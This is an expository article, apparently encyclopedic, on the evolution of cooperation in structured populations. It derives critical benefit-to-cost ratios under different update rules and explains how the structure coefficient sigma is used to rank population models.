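Cox, Durrett and Perkins had already proved the rule b/c > k for infinite lattices of three or more dimensions. Fixation probabilities do not exist on infinite lattices, so they asked whether cooperators eventually occupy any given finite set of sites and stay there.

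Allen and Nowak also extended the exact formula to graphs with links of unequal weight that look the same from every site. They replaced k with an effective number of neighbours, which is the inverse of the probability that two independent random choices, made in proportion to weight, pick the same neighbour. If an individual has half its interactions with one neighbour and a quarter with each of two others, that probability is 3/8, and the effective number of neighbours is about 2.7 instead of 3.

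### Population size and number of neighbours

For a population of 100 under death-birth updating, the formula gives:

| Neighbours per individual, k | Critical ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 4.26 |
| 10 | 12.25 |
| 25 | 49 |
| 49 | 2,401 |
| 50 | infinite |
| 51 | −2,499 |
| 99 | −99 |

For small k the correction to the simple rule is modest, but at k = 25 the true threshold is almost twice k. At k = 50, half the population size, the benefit term vanishes, so the ratio is infinite. With more than 50 neighbours, a larger benefit reduces a cooperator's chance of taking over. The last row is the complete graph, where the ratio is −(N − 1), as in the well-mixed population.

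A ring of four individuals is an example of a graph with N = 2k. When one individual dies, its two neighbors compete for the vacant site. Both neighbors have the same two partners, the dead individual and the one opposite it, so they have received the same benefit. Their payoffs can differ only by the cost of cooperating. On other graphs with N = 2k, competitors may have different partners, but the benefits still cancel on average.

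### Disagreement times

The formula comes from a calculation about neutral drift. Suppose one cooperator appears at a random site and the population then drifts until one strategy has taken over. The disagreement time t_n is the expected number of time steps during which the individuals at the two ends of an n-step random walk, which moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step, hold different strategies. A two-step walk can return to its starting site, in which case both ends are the same individual and the walk contributes zero to t₂.

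Allen and colleagues showed that t_n is also a coalescence time, the expected time for two lineages, traced backwards, to meet at a common ancestor. Every newcomer inherits its strategy from a neighbour, so a lineage traced backwards takes a random walk on the graph. Two individuals can hold different strategies only if their lineages have not yet met.

For the short distances that matter here, the average meeting time on a regular graph equals the average number of steps a single random walker needs to reach a fixed site from the same distance. Chen derived these averages from the fact that a walker on a regular graph of N sites takes N steps on average to return to its starting site.

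- Its first step takes it to a neighbouring site. From there it needs another N − 1 steps on average, so t₁ = N − 1.
- After one more step it is two random steps from home, and has N − 2 steps left on average. This average includes walkers that have already returned. So t₂ = N − 2.
- To find t₃, make every walker take a third step, including those that the second step brought home. The third step uses up one of the remaining steps. But a fraction 1/k of the walkers were already home, and forcing them out again adds a whole round trip of N steps. So t₃ = N − 2 − 1 + N/k = N − 3 + N/k.

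For N = 100 and k = 4, the three disagreement times are 99, 98 and 122. The number of neighbours affects only t₃.

### Competitors one step away and two steps away

Under weak selection, these neutral times are enough to compare a cooperator's payoff with that of a competitor n steps away. The cooperator always incurs the cost c, but the competitor incurs it only while it also cooperates. The cooperator's disadvantage is therefore proportional to c × t_n and grows the longer their strategies differ.

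The benefits depend on their partners. The cooperator's partners are one step away from it, while the competitor's partners are n + 1 steps away from it. If those more distant individuals disagree with the cooperator for longer than its own partners do, the cooperator receives more help than its competitor. Its overall payoff advantage is therefore proportional to

b(t_{n+1} − t₁) − c × t_n

Under death-birth updating, the neighbours of a vacant site compete to fill it. Any two neighbours of the same site are two steps apart, so n = 2 and the critical ratio is

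(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

With N = 100 and k = 4, the critical ratio is 98/(122 − 99) = 98/23, or about 4.26. The general formulas for the disagreement times give a ratio of k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

Under birth-death updating, the boundary between cooperators and defectors moves when an individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a neighbour of the other type. Everyone in the population competes to reproduce, but this affects both sides of the boundary equally. What matters is whether the cooperator or the neighbouring defector has the higher payoff, so n = 1. The cooperator's advantage is then proportional to b(t₂ − t₁) − c × t₁, or −b − c(N − 1), and the critical ratio is

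(b/c)* = t₁/(t₂ − t₁) = −(N − 1)

This is the ratio for every regular graph, however few neighbours each individual has.

The benefit counts against the cooperator because t₂ is smaller than t₁. The cooperator competes with the same neighbours it helps. Each neighbour receives help from the cooperator, which cannot help itself, so the neighbours receive slightly more help on average than it does.

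Pair approximation gives nearly the same result for a large population. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator has an advantage because it has one more helper than a competing defector. Under birth-death updating, the competing defector is the cooperator's neighbour and receives b from it directly, which offsets the extra helper. Both then receive the same help, but only the cooperator bears the cost of giving it. Pavlogiannis, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Cellular cooperation with shift updating and repulsion*, use this equality to explain why no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation under birth-death updating.

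### Imitation and pairwise comparison

Pairwise comparison is another contest between neighbours, so again n = 1 and the critical ratio is −(N − 1).

Under imitation, a cooperator competes with individuals one and two steps away. When one of its neighbours revises its strategy, the cooperator competes with that neighbour and with the neighbour's other neighbours. When the cooperator itself revises, it competes with all its own neighbours. Across all these contests, competitors one step away have a weight of 2/(k + 2) and those two steps away have a weight of k/(k + 2). With four neighbours, one third of the competition is with immediate neighbours.

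Combining the advantages at the two distances with these weights gives

(b/c)* = [N(k + 2) − 2k − 2]/(N − 2k − 2)

This agrees with Chen's exact result. It approaches k + 2 in a large population, in line with pair approximation, and becomes infinite at N = 2k + 2, so imitation stops favouring cooperation at a slightly lower number of neighbours than death-birth updating does. For a population of 100 the rules compare as follows:

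| Update rule | A cooperator's competitors | Ratio for k = 4 | Ratio for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | Individuals two steps away | 4.26 | 12.25 |
| Imitation | Individuals one and two steps away | 6.56 | 15.10 |
| Pairwise comparison | Neighbours | −99 | −99 |
| Birth-death | Neighbours | −99 | −99 |

On a complete graph, all four rules give a critical ratio of −(N − 1). Everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, so there are no competitors further away.

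### Who loses when a neighbour gains

Taylor and colleagues derived their result using inclusive fitness, Hamilton's method of judging an act by its effects on everyone's reproductive success, weighted by how closely each affected individual is related to the actor. Because population size is constant, any gain for one individual is a loss for others, and the method must count both.

Suppose an individual helps a neighbour. Under birth-death updating, the neighbour becomes more likely to reproduce, and its extra offspring replace its neighbours, who can be reached from the helper in two steps and include the helper itself. Under death-birth updating, the neighbour can use its extra fecundity only when a site next to it falls vacant. Its gain is then a loss for the others competing for that site, who can be reached from the helper in three steps.

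Relatedness in this calculation is the probability that two individuals share an ancestor with no mutation since. It falls as the disagreement time rises. The value of helping therefore depends on whether the losers are more or less closely related to the helper than the beneficiary is:

| Update rule | Distance from helper to beneficiary | Distance from helper to losers | Effect of the benefit |
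|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 1 step | 2 steps | b(t₂ − t₁) = −b |
| Death-birth | 1 step | 3 steps | b(t₃ − t₁) = b(N/k − 2) |

The cost works the same way in reverse. A helper that gives up some fecundity makes room for its competitors, who are one step away under birth-death updating, which gives the cost term c × t₁, and two steps away under death-birth updating, which gives c × t₂. The inclusive-fitness calculation thus gives the same answer as comparing payoffs, but it traces the effects of one individual's act, while the payoff comparison measures how much help each competitor receives.

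Under birth-death updating, cooperation fails even when individuals help someone further away than the neighbours they compete with. Taylor and colleagues showed this by allowing the network of interactions to differ from the network on which offspring spread. The effect was still −b − c(N − 1), whoever received the help. Biologists often explain the failure by saying that individuals help and compete with the same neighbours, but given this result, Allen and Nowak consider that explanation incomplete.

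The more general reason is that every individual inherits its type from a neighbour, with a small chance of mutation. A beneficiary is therefore slightly less related to the helper than the beneficiary's neighbours are on average. The beneficiary's extra offspring replace those neighbours, so the helper's relatives lose slightly more than they gain, even if the beneficiary lives far away.

Allen and Nowak found an exception when a cooperator receives part of its own benefit. If a fraction p of each individual's interactions is with itself, birth-death updating favors cooperation when b(Np − 1) > c(N − 1). With N = 100 and p = 0.2, the critical ratio is about 5.2. In a large population the condition becomes pb > c, which means that the benefit a cooperator gives itself must exceed the cost of cooperating.

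Under death-birth updating, the choice of beneficiary does matter. In Taylor and colleagues' result, the benefit term is b(Nd − 2), where d is the probability that an individual's next offspring replaces a randomly chosen partner. If partners are neighbours on a regular graph, d is 1/k. If individuals help anyone in the population at random, d falls to 1/(N − 1) and the critical ratio becomes −(N − 1), even though offspring still spread only to neighbouring sites. For cooperation to spread, therefore, individuals must help those nearby as well as disperse their offspring locally.

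### The order of events and the step at which payoffs matter

The standard birth-death and death-birth rules differ in the step at which payoffs act as well as in the order of the two events. Payoffs affect the first choice under birth-death updating and the second under death-birth updating, so the order of events, for which the rules are named, may not be the only cause of their different results.

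Allen and Nowak separated the two factors by including versions in which payoffs affect death. In one, a random individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a neighbour, with low-payoff neighbours more likely to die. In the other, low-payoff individuals are more likely to die anywhere in the population, and a random neighbour fills the vacant place. For regular graphs, the four combinations give:

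| | Payoffs affect the first choice, among the whole population | Payoffs affect the second choice, among neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Birth comes first | −(N − 1) | k(N − 2)/(N − 2k) |
| Death comes first | −(N − 1) | k(N − 2)/(N − 2k) |

The order of birth and death does not affect the ratio. If payoffs affect the second choice, the competitors are neighbours of the same individual, two steps apart, whether they compete to reproduce or to survive. If payoffs affect the first choice, the competitors are direct neighbours, one step apart, and the comparison is which of them is more likely to reproduce or less likely to die.

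The same distinction matters for mutants whose advantage is constant, regardless of what others do. The isothermal theorem states that, on regular graphs and certain others, such mutants have the same fixation probability as in a well-mixed population. The original proof covered birth-death updating and mutants that differ in birth rate. Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2015), in *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes*, proved that under death-birth updating the theorem holds only for mutants that differ in death rate. In both cases, selection affects which individual is chosen from the whole population.

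A paper that reports a threshold for "birth-death updating" needs to state whether birth or death depends on payoff, because two models with this name can have critical ratios of −99 and 4.26 on the same lattice of 100 individuals.

### Mixing the two rules

Natural populations do not follow a strict sequence of one birth and one death. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, asked what happens when both kinds of event occur. In their model, each step follows death-birth updating with probability q and birth-death updating otherwise. Using pair approximation for a large regular graph, they found that selection favours cooperation if

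b/c > k/q

With four neighbours and equal shares of the two update rules, the threshold is 8. Halving the share of death-birth steps doubles the threshold. Simulations on a small square lattice agreed well with the approximation's predictions, even though the approximation assumes no loops and the lattice has many.

Zukewich and colleagues attribute the result to two opposing effects. Cooperators gain from having other cooperators nearby, but under birth-death updating they also make their neighbours more likely to reproduce and replace them. In a large population, the two effects cancel exactly under pure birth-death updating. With any share of death-birth steps, they no longer cancel, and a large enough benefit allows cooperation to spread. Zukewich and colleagues conclude that results based on birth-death updating alone may not hold after small changes to the model.

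That conclusion needs some qualification for finite populations. On a regular graph the two rules are identical under neutral drift, so the disagreement times also apply to the mixture. Weighting the benefit and cost terms of the two rules by q and 1 − q gives

(b/c)* = (N − 1 − q)/(qN/k − 1 − q)

For k = 4 this compares with the large-population result as follows:

| Share of death-birth steps, q | Large population, k/q | Population of 100 |
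|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.26 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.95 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 70.6 |
| 0.04 | 100 | −2,474 |
| 0 | none | −99 |

In a finite population, a positive threshold exists only if q, the proportion of death-birth steps, is greater than k/(N − k). With 100 individuals, more than one step in 24 must follow death-birth updating if each individual has four neighbours, and more than one in nine if each has ten. Mixtures with fewer death-birth steps fail to favour cooperation, whatever the benefit. In the limit of an infinite population, only pure birth-death updating fails in this way.

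### Comparing ratios across update rules

Under death-birth updating, a regular graph where each site has four neighbours supports cooperation better than one of the same size where each has ten. Under birth-death updating or pairwise comparison, the two graphs have the same critical ratio and neither supports cooperation. The critical ratio therefore depends on both the graph and the update rule. The result for birth-death updating also holds on weighted graphs that look the same from every site, provided that no individual interacts with itself, but birth-death updating can favour cooperation on some less symmetric weighted graphs.

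Comparing two graphs under different update rules doesn't show which is better for cooperation. In a population of 100, the critical ratio is 6.68 for death-birth updating with six neighbours and 6.56 for imitation with four. These values are almost equal because imitation, which requires a higher ratio on the same graph, is paired here with the sparser graph. Under either rule alone, the graph with four neighbours has a clearly lower critical ratio.

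The problem also arises when theory and simulation use different update rules. Wang and colleagues' 2026 review describes pairwise comparison as computationally efficient for simulations, and death-birth updating as able to produce non-trivial results. A threshold calculated for death-birth updating does not apply to a simulation that uses pairwise comparison, even on the same lattice.

A sound comparison between update rules uses the same graph, the same game, and the same way of combining payoffs and introducing mutants. If both critical ratios are positive, the rules lead to different outcomes when b/c lies between them. On a regular graph of 100 individuals with four neighbours each, selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating but opposes it under imitation if b/c is between 4.26 and 6.56. A negative critical ratio cannot be ranked against a positive one in this way, because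 it means that no positive benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

The critical ratios under the two rules can be compared even if selection is stronger under one of them, because any factor common to B and C cancels. That factor does affect how much the fixation probability changes, so the ratios alone don't determine which rule raises cooperators' fixation probability more.

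Pavlogiannis and colleagues compare update rules for large populations arranged in a ring. Birth-death updating never favours cooperation, death-birth updating favours it only if b/c > 2, and a third rule, shift updating, favours it if b/c > 1. Under shift updating, an individual reproduces with a probability that depends on its payoff, a random individual anywhere in the ring dies, and those in between shift along to make room for the offspring. Cooperators and defectors each form a single block. Only the two defectors at the edges of their block receive help, while most cooperators have cooperating neighbours on both sides. In a large population, the cooperators' total fecundity therefore exceeds that of an equal number of defectors whenever b > c.

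Changing the update rule can alter several things at once, so even a sound comparison does not by itself identify the cause of a difference. *The cancellation effect at the group level* compares birth-death and shift updating in a population divided into groups. Relatedness tends to be higher under birth-death updating, which alone would make cooperation easier. But under birth-death updating, local competition between groups also adds a term that makes cooperation harder and is absent under shift updating, so a difference between the two thresholds combines both effects.

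A ranking of update rules on one graph may not hold on another. Shift updating did not favour cooperation even at b/c = 4 when researchers extended it from a ring to a two-dimensional grid by moving individuals along a random shortest path between the birth and the death. The movements broke up the clusters of cooperators, which gave defectors more neighbours to exploit. In simulations with strong selection, Pavlogiannis and colleagues obtained cooperation below b/c = 4 only after adding a repulsive force between cooperators and defectors that kept the clusters together.

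## From a threshold to a ranking of models, 2006–2016

Researchers also use the critical ratio to compare models that have no graph in common. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, set five explanations for cooperation side by side and gave each a simple threshold for b/c:

- Kin selection: individuals help relatives, and r is the probability that two relatives share a gene.
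- Direct reciprocity: the same two individuals meet repeatedly, and w is the probability of another round.
- Indirect reciprocity: individuals refuse to help those they know to be defectors, and q is the probability of knowing someone's reputation.
- Network reciprocity: individuals help their k neighbours on a graph, under death-birth updating.
- Group selection: the population consists of m groups of up to n members, and groups of cooperators grow and split faster.

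### Five thresholds and three tests

Nowak's table has three thresholds for each mechanism. One is for evolutionary stability. Cooperation is evolutionarily stable if R > T, so that a rare defector in an infinite population of cooperators earns less than the cooperators do. The other two thresholds are for the relative and neutral benchmarks, which in large populations become R + S > T + P and R + 2S > T + 2P, respectively.

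| Mechanism | Evolutionary stability | Relative benchmark | Neutral benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | 1/r | 1/r | 1/r |
| Direct reciprocity | 1/w | (2 − w)/w | (3 − 2w)/w |
| Indirect reciprocity | 1/q | (2 − q)/q | (3 − 2q)/q |
| Network reciprocity | k | k | k |
| Group selection | 1 + n/m | 1 + n/m | 1 + n/m |

The five rules of the title are the thresholds in the first column. For direct reciprocity, two tit-for-tat players cooperate for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds, so each earns (b − c)/(1 − w). Against a constant defector, a tit-for-tat player loses c in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the defector gains b. Cooperation is therefore stable if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, or b/c > 1/w. The choice of test makes a large difference, since with w = 1/2 the three tests give thresholds of 2, 3 and 4. If b/c is 2.5, a large population of tit-for-tat players resists defectors,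 but under weak selection a single tit-for-tat player among defectors is less likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant.

For kin selection, network reciprocity and group selection, the three tests give the same result. Nowak represents each of these mechanisms by a payoff table in which switching to cooperation changes a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does. With kin selection, for example, a player counts r times its partner's payoff as its own, so cooperating always adds br − c. The benchmarks give the same result in the donation game for the same reason.

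In the supporting material, Nowak derives the network rule from fixation probabilities calculated by pair approximation. For group selection, he multiplies a cooperator's chance of taking over its group by the chance that a cooperative group replaces all the others. This gives b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which simplifies to b/c > 1 + n/m when there are many groups. With ten groups of ten, the full formula gives a threshold of 2.25 and the simplified one gives 2. He derives the thresholds 1/w and 1/q from evolutionary stability. He calls them necessary conditions because if tit-for-tat cannot resist invasion by defectors, no other cooperative strategy can.

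Comparing the headline thresholds can therefore rank the models in the wrong order. If two partners meet again with probability 1/3, the threshold for direct reciprocity is 3, lower than the threshold of 4 for a large graph where each individual has four neighbours. By the neutral benchmark, direct reciprocity needs a ratio of 7, while the graph still needs 4.

Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, divide the five mechanisms in the same way. In their analysis, the two kinds of reciprocity reduce only the temptation to exploit a cooperator, while the other three also reduce the incentive to defect out of caution.

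### The structure coefficient

Comparing models fairly requires applying the same test to each. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009) supplied one in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, with a theorem that covers many kinds of population structure. In their setting, an offspring inherits its parent's strategy with probability 1 − u and otherwise takes a random one. Mutation keeps reintroducing both strategies, so neither takes over permanently. Selection favours cooperation if cooperators make up more than half the population on average over the long run. When mutation is very rare, this condition is the same as the relative benchmark, ρ_C > ρ_D.

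The theorem assumes weak selection and payoffs that are sums or averages over interactions. It also makes two assumptions about the update rule:

- Either birth or death depends on payoff, but not both. The other event happens to every individual with the same probability.
- The rule treats the two strategies alike except for their payoffs.

Death-birth updating meets both conditions. Standard birth-death updating fails the first, because an individual's chance of being replaced depends on its neighbours' payoffs. Tarnita and colleagues report that the result still holds for this rule when mutation is rare, but needs a different proof.

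The proof for the other rules has two steps. Payoffs enter the model only after multiplication by δ, so the first-order effect of selection is a weighted sum of the four payoffs. For some weights, selection favours cooperation if

α₁R + α₂S > α₃T + α₄P

The second step swaps the names of the strategies, which exchanges R with P and S with T. Selection then favours defection if α₁P + α₂T > α₃S + α₄R. Apart from ties, it favours cooperation whenever it does not favour defection, so the condition for cooperation is also α₄R + α₃S > α₂T + α₁P. The two conditions for cooperation can agree for every game only if α₁ = α₄ and α₂ = α₃. Two weights remain, α for meetings between players of the same type and β for meetings between different types. Dividing by β gives

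σR + S > T + σP

where the structure coefficient, σ, equals α/β. Its value varies with the structure, the update rule, how large the population is and how often strategies mutate, but the payoffs have no effect on it. The division is valid only if β is positive, meaning that cooperators benefit when S, their payoff against a defector, rises. Tarnita and colleagues expect this to hold in most cases.

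### From σ to the critical ratio

In the donation game, R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. The condition becomes σ(b − c) − c > b, or

b(σ − 1) > c(σ + 1)

If σ is greater than 1, dividing by c(σ − 1) gives the critical ratio:

(b/c)* = (σ + 1)/(σ − 1)

If σ is between 0 and 1, the formula gives a negative ratio and no positive benefit is large enough. Solving the formula for σ gives σ = [(b/c)* + 1]/[(b/c)* − 1].

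For a well-mixed population, the relative benchmark was R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2). Dividing by N gives σ = (N − 2)/N, so the formula yields the familiar critical ratio of −(N − 1). For a large regular graph with k neighbours per individual under death-birth updating, the critical ratio is k, so σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). This makes σ 3 for two neighbours, 1.67 for four and 1.22 for ten.

Because σ does not depend on the game, a value calculated from the donation game applies to every other two-strategy game. A single round of the game in the tit-for-tat example has R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Selection favours cooperation in that round if 3σ > 5 + σ, which means σ > 2.5. Among large regular graphs, only the cycle meets this condition.

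In a stag hunt where a successful joint hunt yields 5 and hunting hares yields 3, selection favours stag hunting when 5σ > 3 + 3σ, or σ > 1.5. It therefore favours hare hunting in a large well-mixed population, where σ is close to 1, but stag hunting on a large graph where each individual has four neighbours.

### Phenotypes, tags and sets

The theorem also covers models without a fixed graph. In one, each individual has a phenotype, represented by a whole number, and interacts only with others that share it. An offspring's number is the same as its parent's or differs by one. All individuals compete with one another to reproduce. Nowak and colleagues found that σ rises with the rate at which phenotypes mutate. For a large population with rare strategy mutation, its upper limit is 1 + √3, or about 2.73, which gives a critical ratio of about 2.15.

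For individuals that carry one of K tags, *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* gives a critical ratio of (K + 1)/(K − 1) when mutation is rare, so σ equals the number of tags.

Another model replaces phenotypes with sets, such as workplaces or clubs. Individuals interact with members of their own sets, but may imitate anyone in the population, copying both strategy and memberships. Chen, Chen and Fu (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, derived a formula for phenotypes that can mutate to any other phenotype, which is the same model as sets with one membership each. With M sets and rare strategy mutation, it becomes

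σ = (ν + 1)[M(2ν + 3) + ν(ν + 2)] / {(ν + 3)[M + ν(ν + 2)]}

Here ν is the population size multiplied by the probability that an offspring joins a random set instead of its parent's. For 100 sets the formula gives:

| ν | σ | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 2.44 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 9.31 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.90 | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 11.1 |

The population resembles a well-mixed one if individuals rarely change sets, because almost everyone ends up in the same set, or if they change too often, because members of a set no longer tend to share a strategy. Nowak and colleagues note that σ has no upper limit in this model, because more sets allow more clustering.

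### Sorting by the reciprocal

With these values, very different models can go in one list. All the models use the relative benchmark and rare strategy mutation, and the star and regular graphs use death-birth updating.

| Model | σ | Critical ratio | Reciprocal of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, N = 100 | 0.98 | −99 | −0.01 |
| Star | 1 | infinite | 0 |
| Large regular graph, k = 10 | 1.22 | 10 | 0.10 |
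| Large regular graph, k = 4 | 1.67 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Phenotype space, frequent phenotype mutation | 2.73 | 2.15 | 0.46 |
| Large cycle | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 100 sets, ν = 10 | 9.31 | 1.24 | 0.81 |

Sorting the list from the lowest critical ratio to the highest would put the well-mixed population first, even though cooperation cannot gain there. Sorting by σ or by the critical ratio's reciprocal avoids this mistake, because both change smoothly where the ratio jumps from plus to minus infinity. For example, in a population of 100 under death-birth updating, increasing the number of neighbours from 49 to 51 changes the ratio from 2,401 to −2,499 but lowers σ only from 1.0008 to 0.9992.

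The reciprocal of the critical ratio is (σ − 1)/(σ + 1). When it is positive, selection favours cooperation if the cost per unit of benefit is below this value, and breaks even if the two are equal. On a large graph where each individual has four neighbours, the limit is a quarter of the benefit. When the reciprocal is zero or negative, selection does not favour cooperation, however small the cost.

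σ has a jump of its own, at a critical ratio of 1. There β is zero, and σ goes from plus infinity to minus infinity. A ratio of 0.5, for example, corresponds to σ = −3, although such a population would favour even help that costs more than it is worth. This cannot happen under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs, where positive ratios always exceed 1. For models in general the reciprocal is the safer measure, provided that C, the coefficient of the cost, is positive.

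### What σ leaves out

σ settles only the relative benchmark. The neutral benchmark gives S and T different weights, so it cannot take the form of the σ condition. The two tests agree for the donation game, but in a stag hunt a favourable σ does not rule out that a single stag hunter does worse than a neutral mutant. Tarnita and colleagues also point out that σ cannot show whether two strategies coexist or whether each resists invasion by the other.

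The critical ratio also depends on the mutation rate. Tarnita and colleagues simulated six individuals with three neighbours each, for which σ is 1 when mutation is rare. At a mutation rate of u = 0.1, they estimated σ to be 0.937. This small change in σ takes the critical ratio from infinity to about −31.

The 2009 theorem proved that σ exists without giving a general way to calculate it. McAvoy and Wakeley (2020), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, provided a method for any fixed population structure. It combines three quantities:

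- a reproductive value for each site, adjusted for mutation;
- the probability, for each pair of sites, that their occupants have the same strategy under neutral drift;
- the effect of a small change in one individual's fecundity on the chance that any given individual replaces another.

The second quantity takes most of the computation. For a population of 50, the method solves a system of linear equations to find the probabilities for all 1,225 pairs.

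McAvoy and Wakeley also found that when payoffs depend on where the players are, the condition for cooperation needs two coefficients for every pair of sites instead of a single coefficient. They compared cooperators who provide a separate benefit b to each neighbour, at a cost of c each time, with cooperators who incur c once and divide a single benefit b among their neighbours. In the second case, each neighbour's share depends on how many neighbours the cooperator has, so two individuals with different numbers of neighbours face different payoffs in the same encounter.

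On a graph of 50 individuals with a few highly connected hubs, selection favoured cooperators who divided the benefit among their neighbours, even with b = 0.9 and c = 1, if mutation was rare. A cooperator at a hub incurs the cost c once and receives shares from many neighbours, so it does well and its offspring fill the surrounding sites. When mutation was frequent, selection slightly disfavoured these cooperators, because offspring at and around the hub were more often defectors.

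On a more even random graph with b = 5 and c = 1, selection favoured both kinds of cooperator over a range of mutation rates. Separate benefits raised the average frequency of cooperators more when mutation was rare, but divided benefits raised it more at somewhat higher rates. A ranking found for rare mutation, the case that fixation probabilities describe, may therefore not apply when mutation is common. McAvoy and Wakeley note that high mutation rates are plausible in cultural evolution.

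### The case for ranking models

Nathanson, Tarnita and Nowak (2009), in *Calculating Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, made the case for ranking explicitly. A higher σ means a lower critical ratio, which they describe as better for the evolution of cooperation, and they count any spatial model with σ > 1 as a mechanism for cooperation. They also gave a direct formula for σ in models where everyone competes with everyone else to reproduce:

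σ = average of (N_D × I_CC) / average of (N_D × I_CD)

N_D is the number of defectors, I_CC is the number of encounters that cooperators have with other cooperators (counting each pair twice), and I_CD is the number they have with defectors. The averages are taken over neutral drift. The original article misprinted this formula, and *Correction* (Nathanson, Tarnita and Nowak, 2010) replaced it.

The well-mixed population provides a check. With i cooperators, I_CC is i(i − 1), I_CD is i(N − i) and N_D is N − i. When mutation is rare, the time the population spends with i cooperators is proportional to 1/[i(N − i)]. With these weights, the numerator is the sum of i − 1 over all mixed states, which equals (N − 1)(N − 2)/2. The denominator is the sum of N − i over the same states, which equals N(N − 1)/2. The ratio is (N − 2)/N, as before.

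In this formula, σ measures how much more often individuals meet their own type than the other type. Researchers can also use the formula to estimate σ from a single simulation of neutral drift, without simulating any game. Nathanson and colleagues applied it to a version of the set model in which people could belong to one, two or three sets. Compared with fixing the number of memberships, letting it vary lowered σ when strategy mutation was rare and raised it when mutation was frequent, so the ranking of these two versions also depended on the mutation rate.

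Kin selection theory gives the same ranking using scaled relatedness, κ, which adjusts the relatedness between giver and receiver for the competition that helping creates among relatives. *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations* notes that a simple transformation connects κ to σ. Hamilton's rule is κb > c, and comparing this with b(σ − 1) > c(σ + 1) gives κ = (σ − 1)/(σ + 1), so scaled relatedness is the reciprocal of the critical ratio. The value of κ is 1/k for a large regular graph under death-birth updating and −1/(N − 1) for a well-mixed population.

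The agreement does not settle what causes cooperation. Nowak and colleagues object to treating kin selection as the universal explanation. They argue that cooperators tend to meet each other because of some mechanism, such as clustering on a graph, and that relatedness becomes an adjustable quantity if researchers redefine it for every model. Their objection is about interpretation and does not affect the algebra that links the two measures.

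Peña, Wu and Traulsen (2016), in *Ordering structured populations in multiplayer cooperation games*, gave the strongest argument for ranking. They define a cooperation game as one in which players always prefer their partners to cooperate and mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection. For two players, this means R > S, T > P and R > P. The σ condition can be written as

σ(R − P) > T − S

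Since R − P is positive, the left side grows with σ. If selection favours cooperation in a game when σ = 1.2, it also does so when σ = 1.7. One population structure therefore cannot be better than another for prisoner's dilemmas but worse for stag hunts. Peña and colleagues conclude that σ ranks all two-player models unambiguously, and that a single game is enough to establish the ranking.

This result is strong because it covers every two-player cooperation game and every structure and update rule to which the σ condition applies. But it concerns only which games pass the test, not how much selection raises a cooperator's fixation probability in a game that passes under both structures. A counterexample published in 2021 relies on this limitation.

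### Games with more than two players

With larger groups of players, even the set of games that pass the test may not give a clear order. In a game with d players, let x_j be a cooperator's payoff when j of the other players cooperate, and y_j a defector's. Selection favours cooperation under the relative benchmark if

σ₀(x₀ − y_{d−1}) + σ₁(x₁ − y_{d−2}) + … + σ_{d−1}(x_{d−1} − y₀) > 0

Each bracket compares a cooperator and a defector that have the same number of co-players of their own type, from none in the first bracket to all in the last. There are now d coefficients. If none is negative, Peña and colleagues scale them to add up to 1 and treat them as the probabilities of having each possible number of co-players of one's own type.

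Consider two hypothetical structures for three-player games. Structure 1 has coefficients 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, while structure 2 has 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In game A, a cooperator earns 0, 2 or 3 when none, one or both of the others cooperate, and a defector earns 0, 1 or 4. The three brackets are −4, 1 and 3. In game B, a cooperator earns 0, 1 or 5 and a defector earns 0, 2 or 3, so the brackets are −3, −1 and 5. The weighted sums are:

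| | Structure 1 | Structure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Game A | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Game B | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Structure 1 favours cooperation only in game A, where the first cooperating partner brings most of the gain, and structure 2 favours it only in game B, where cooperation brings a large gain only if all three players cooperate.

A linear public goods game, in which each contribution adds the same amount to everyone's payoff, would not reveal this difference. Its outcome depends only on the average number of co-players of one's own type, which is 1 for both structures, so both would have the same critical ratio.

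Peña and colleagues propose two ways to order structures in multiplayer games. One, the containment order, ranks structure A above structure B if A favours cooperation in every game where B does. A is certain to rank above B if its coefficients are lower than B's for small numbers of like co-players and higher for large numbers, and the two sets cross only once. The brackets never decrease from left to right in a cooperation game, so moving weight to the right cannot hurt cooperators. If the two sets of coefficients cross twice, as in the example, neither structure ranks above the other.

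Some familiar comparisons still hold under this stricter test. Under death-birth updating, a cycle ranks above a well-mixed population of the same size for any number of players. The comparison between a cycle of 1,000 individuals and a population of ten groups of 100 depends on the number of players. In the donation game, the cycle's critical ratio is about 2, while Nowak's formula gives 13.5 for the groups. The cycle also ranks higher in games with few players, but with more players the two structures cannot be ranked by containment.

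For such cases, Peña and colleagues use the volume order, which ranks models by the share of all cooperation games with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which selection favours cooperation. For two-player games in a large well-mixed population, the share is 3/5. In such a population, selection never favours cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. It favours cooperation in half of the stag hunts and half of the snowdrift games (where each player does best by doing the opposite of its partner), and always in the two remaining classes, where cooperating pays whatever the partner does. By this measure, the cycle of 1,000 favours cooperation more than the ten groups do when games have few players, and less when they have many.

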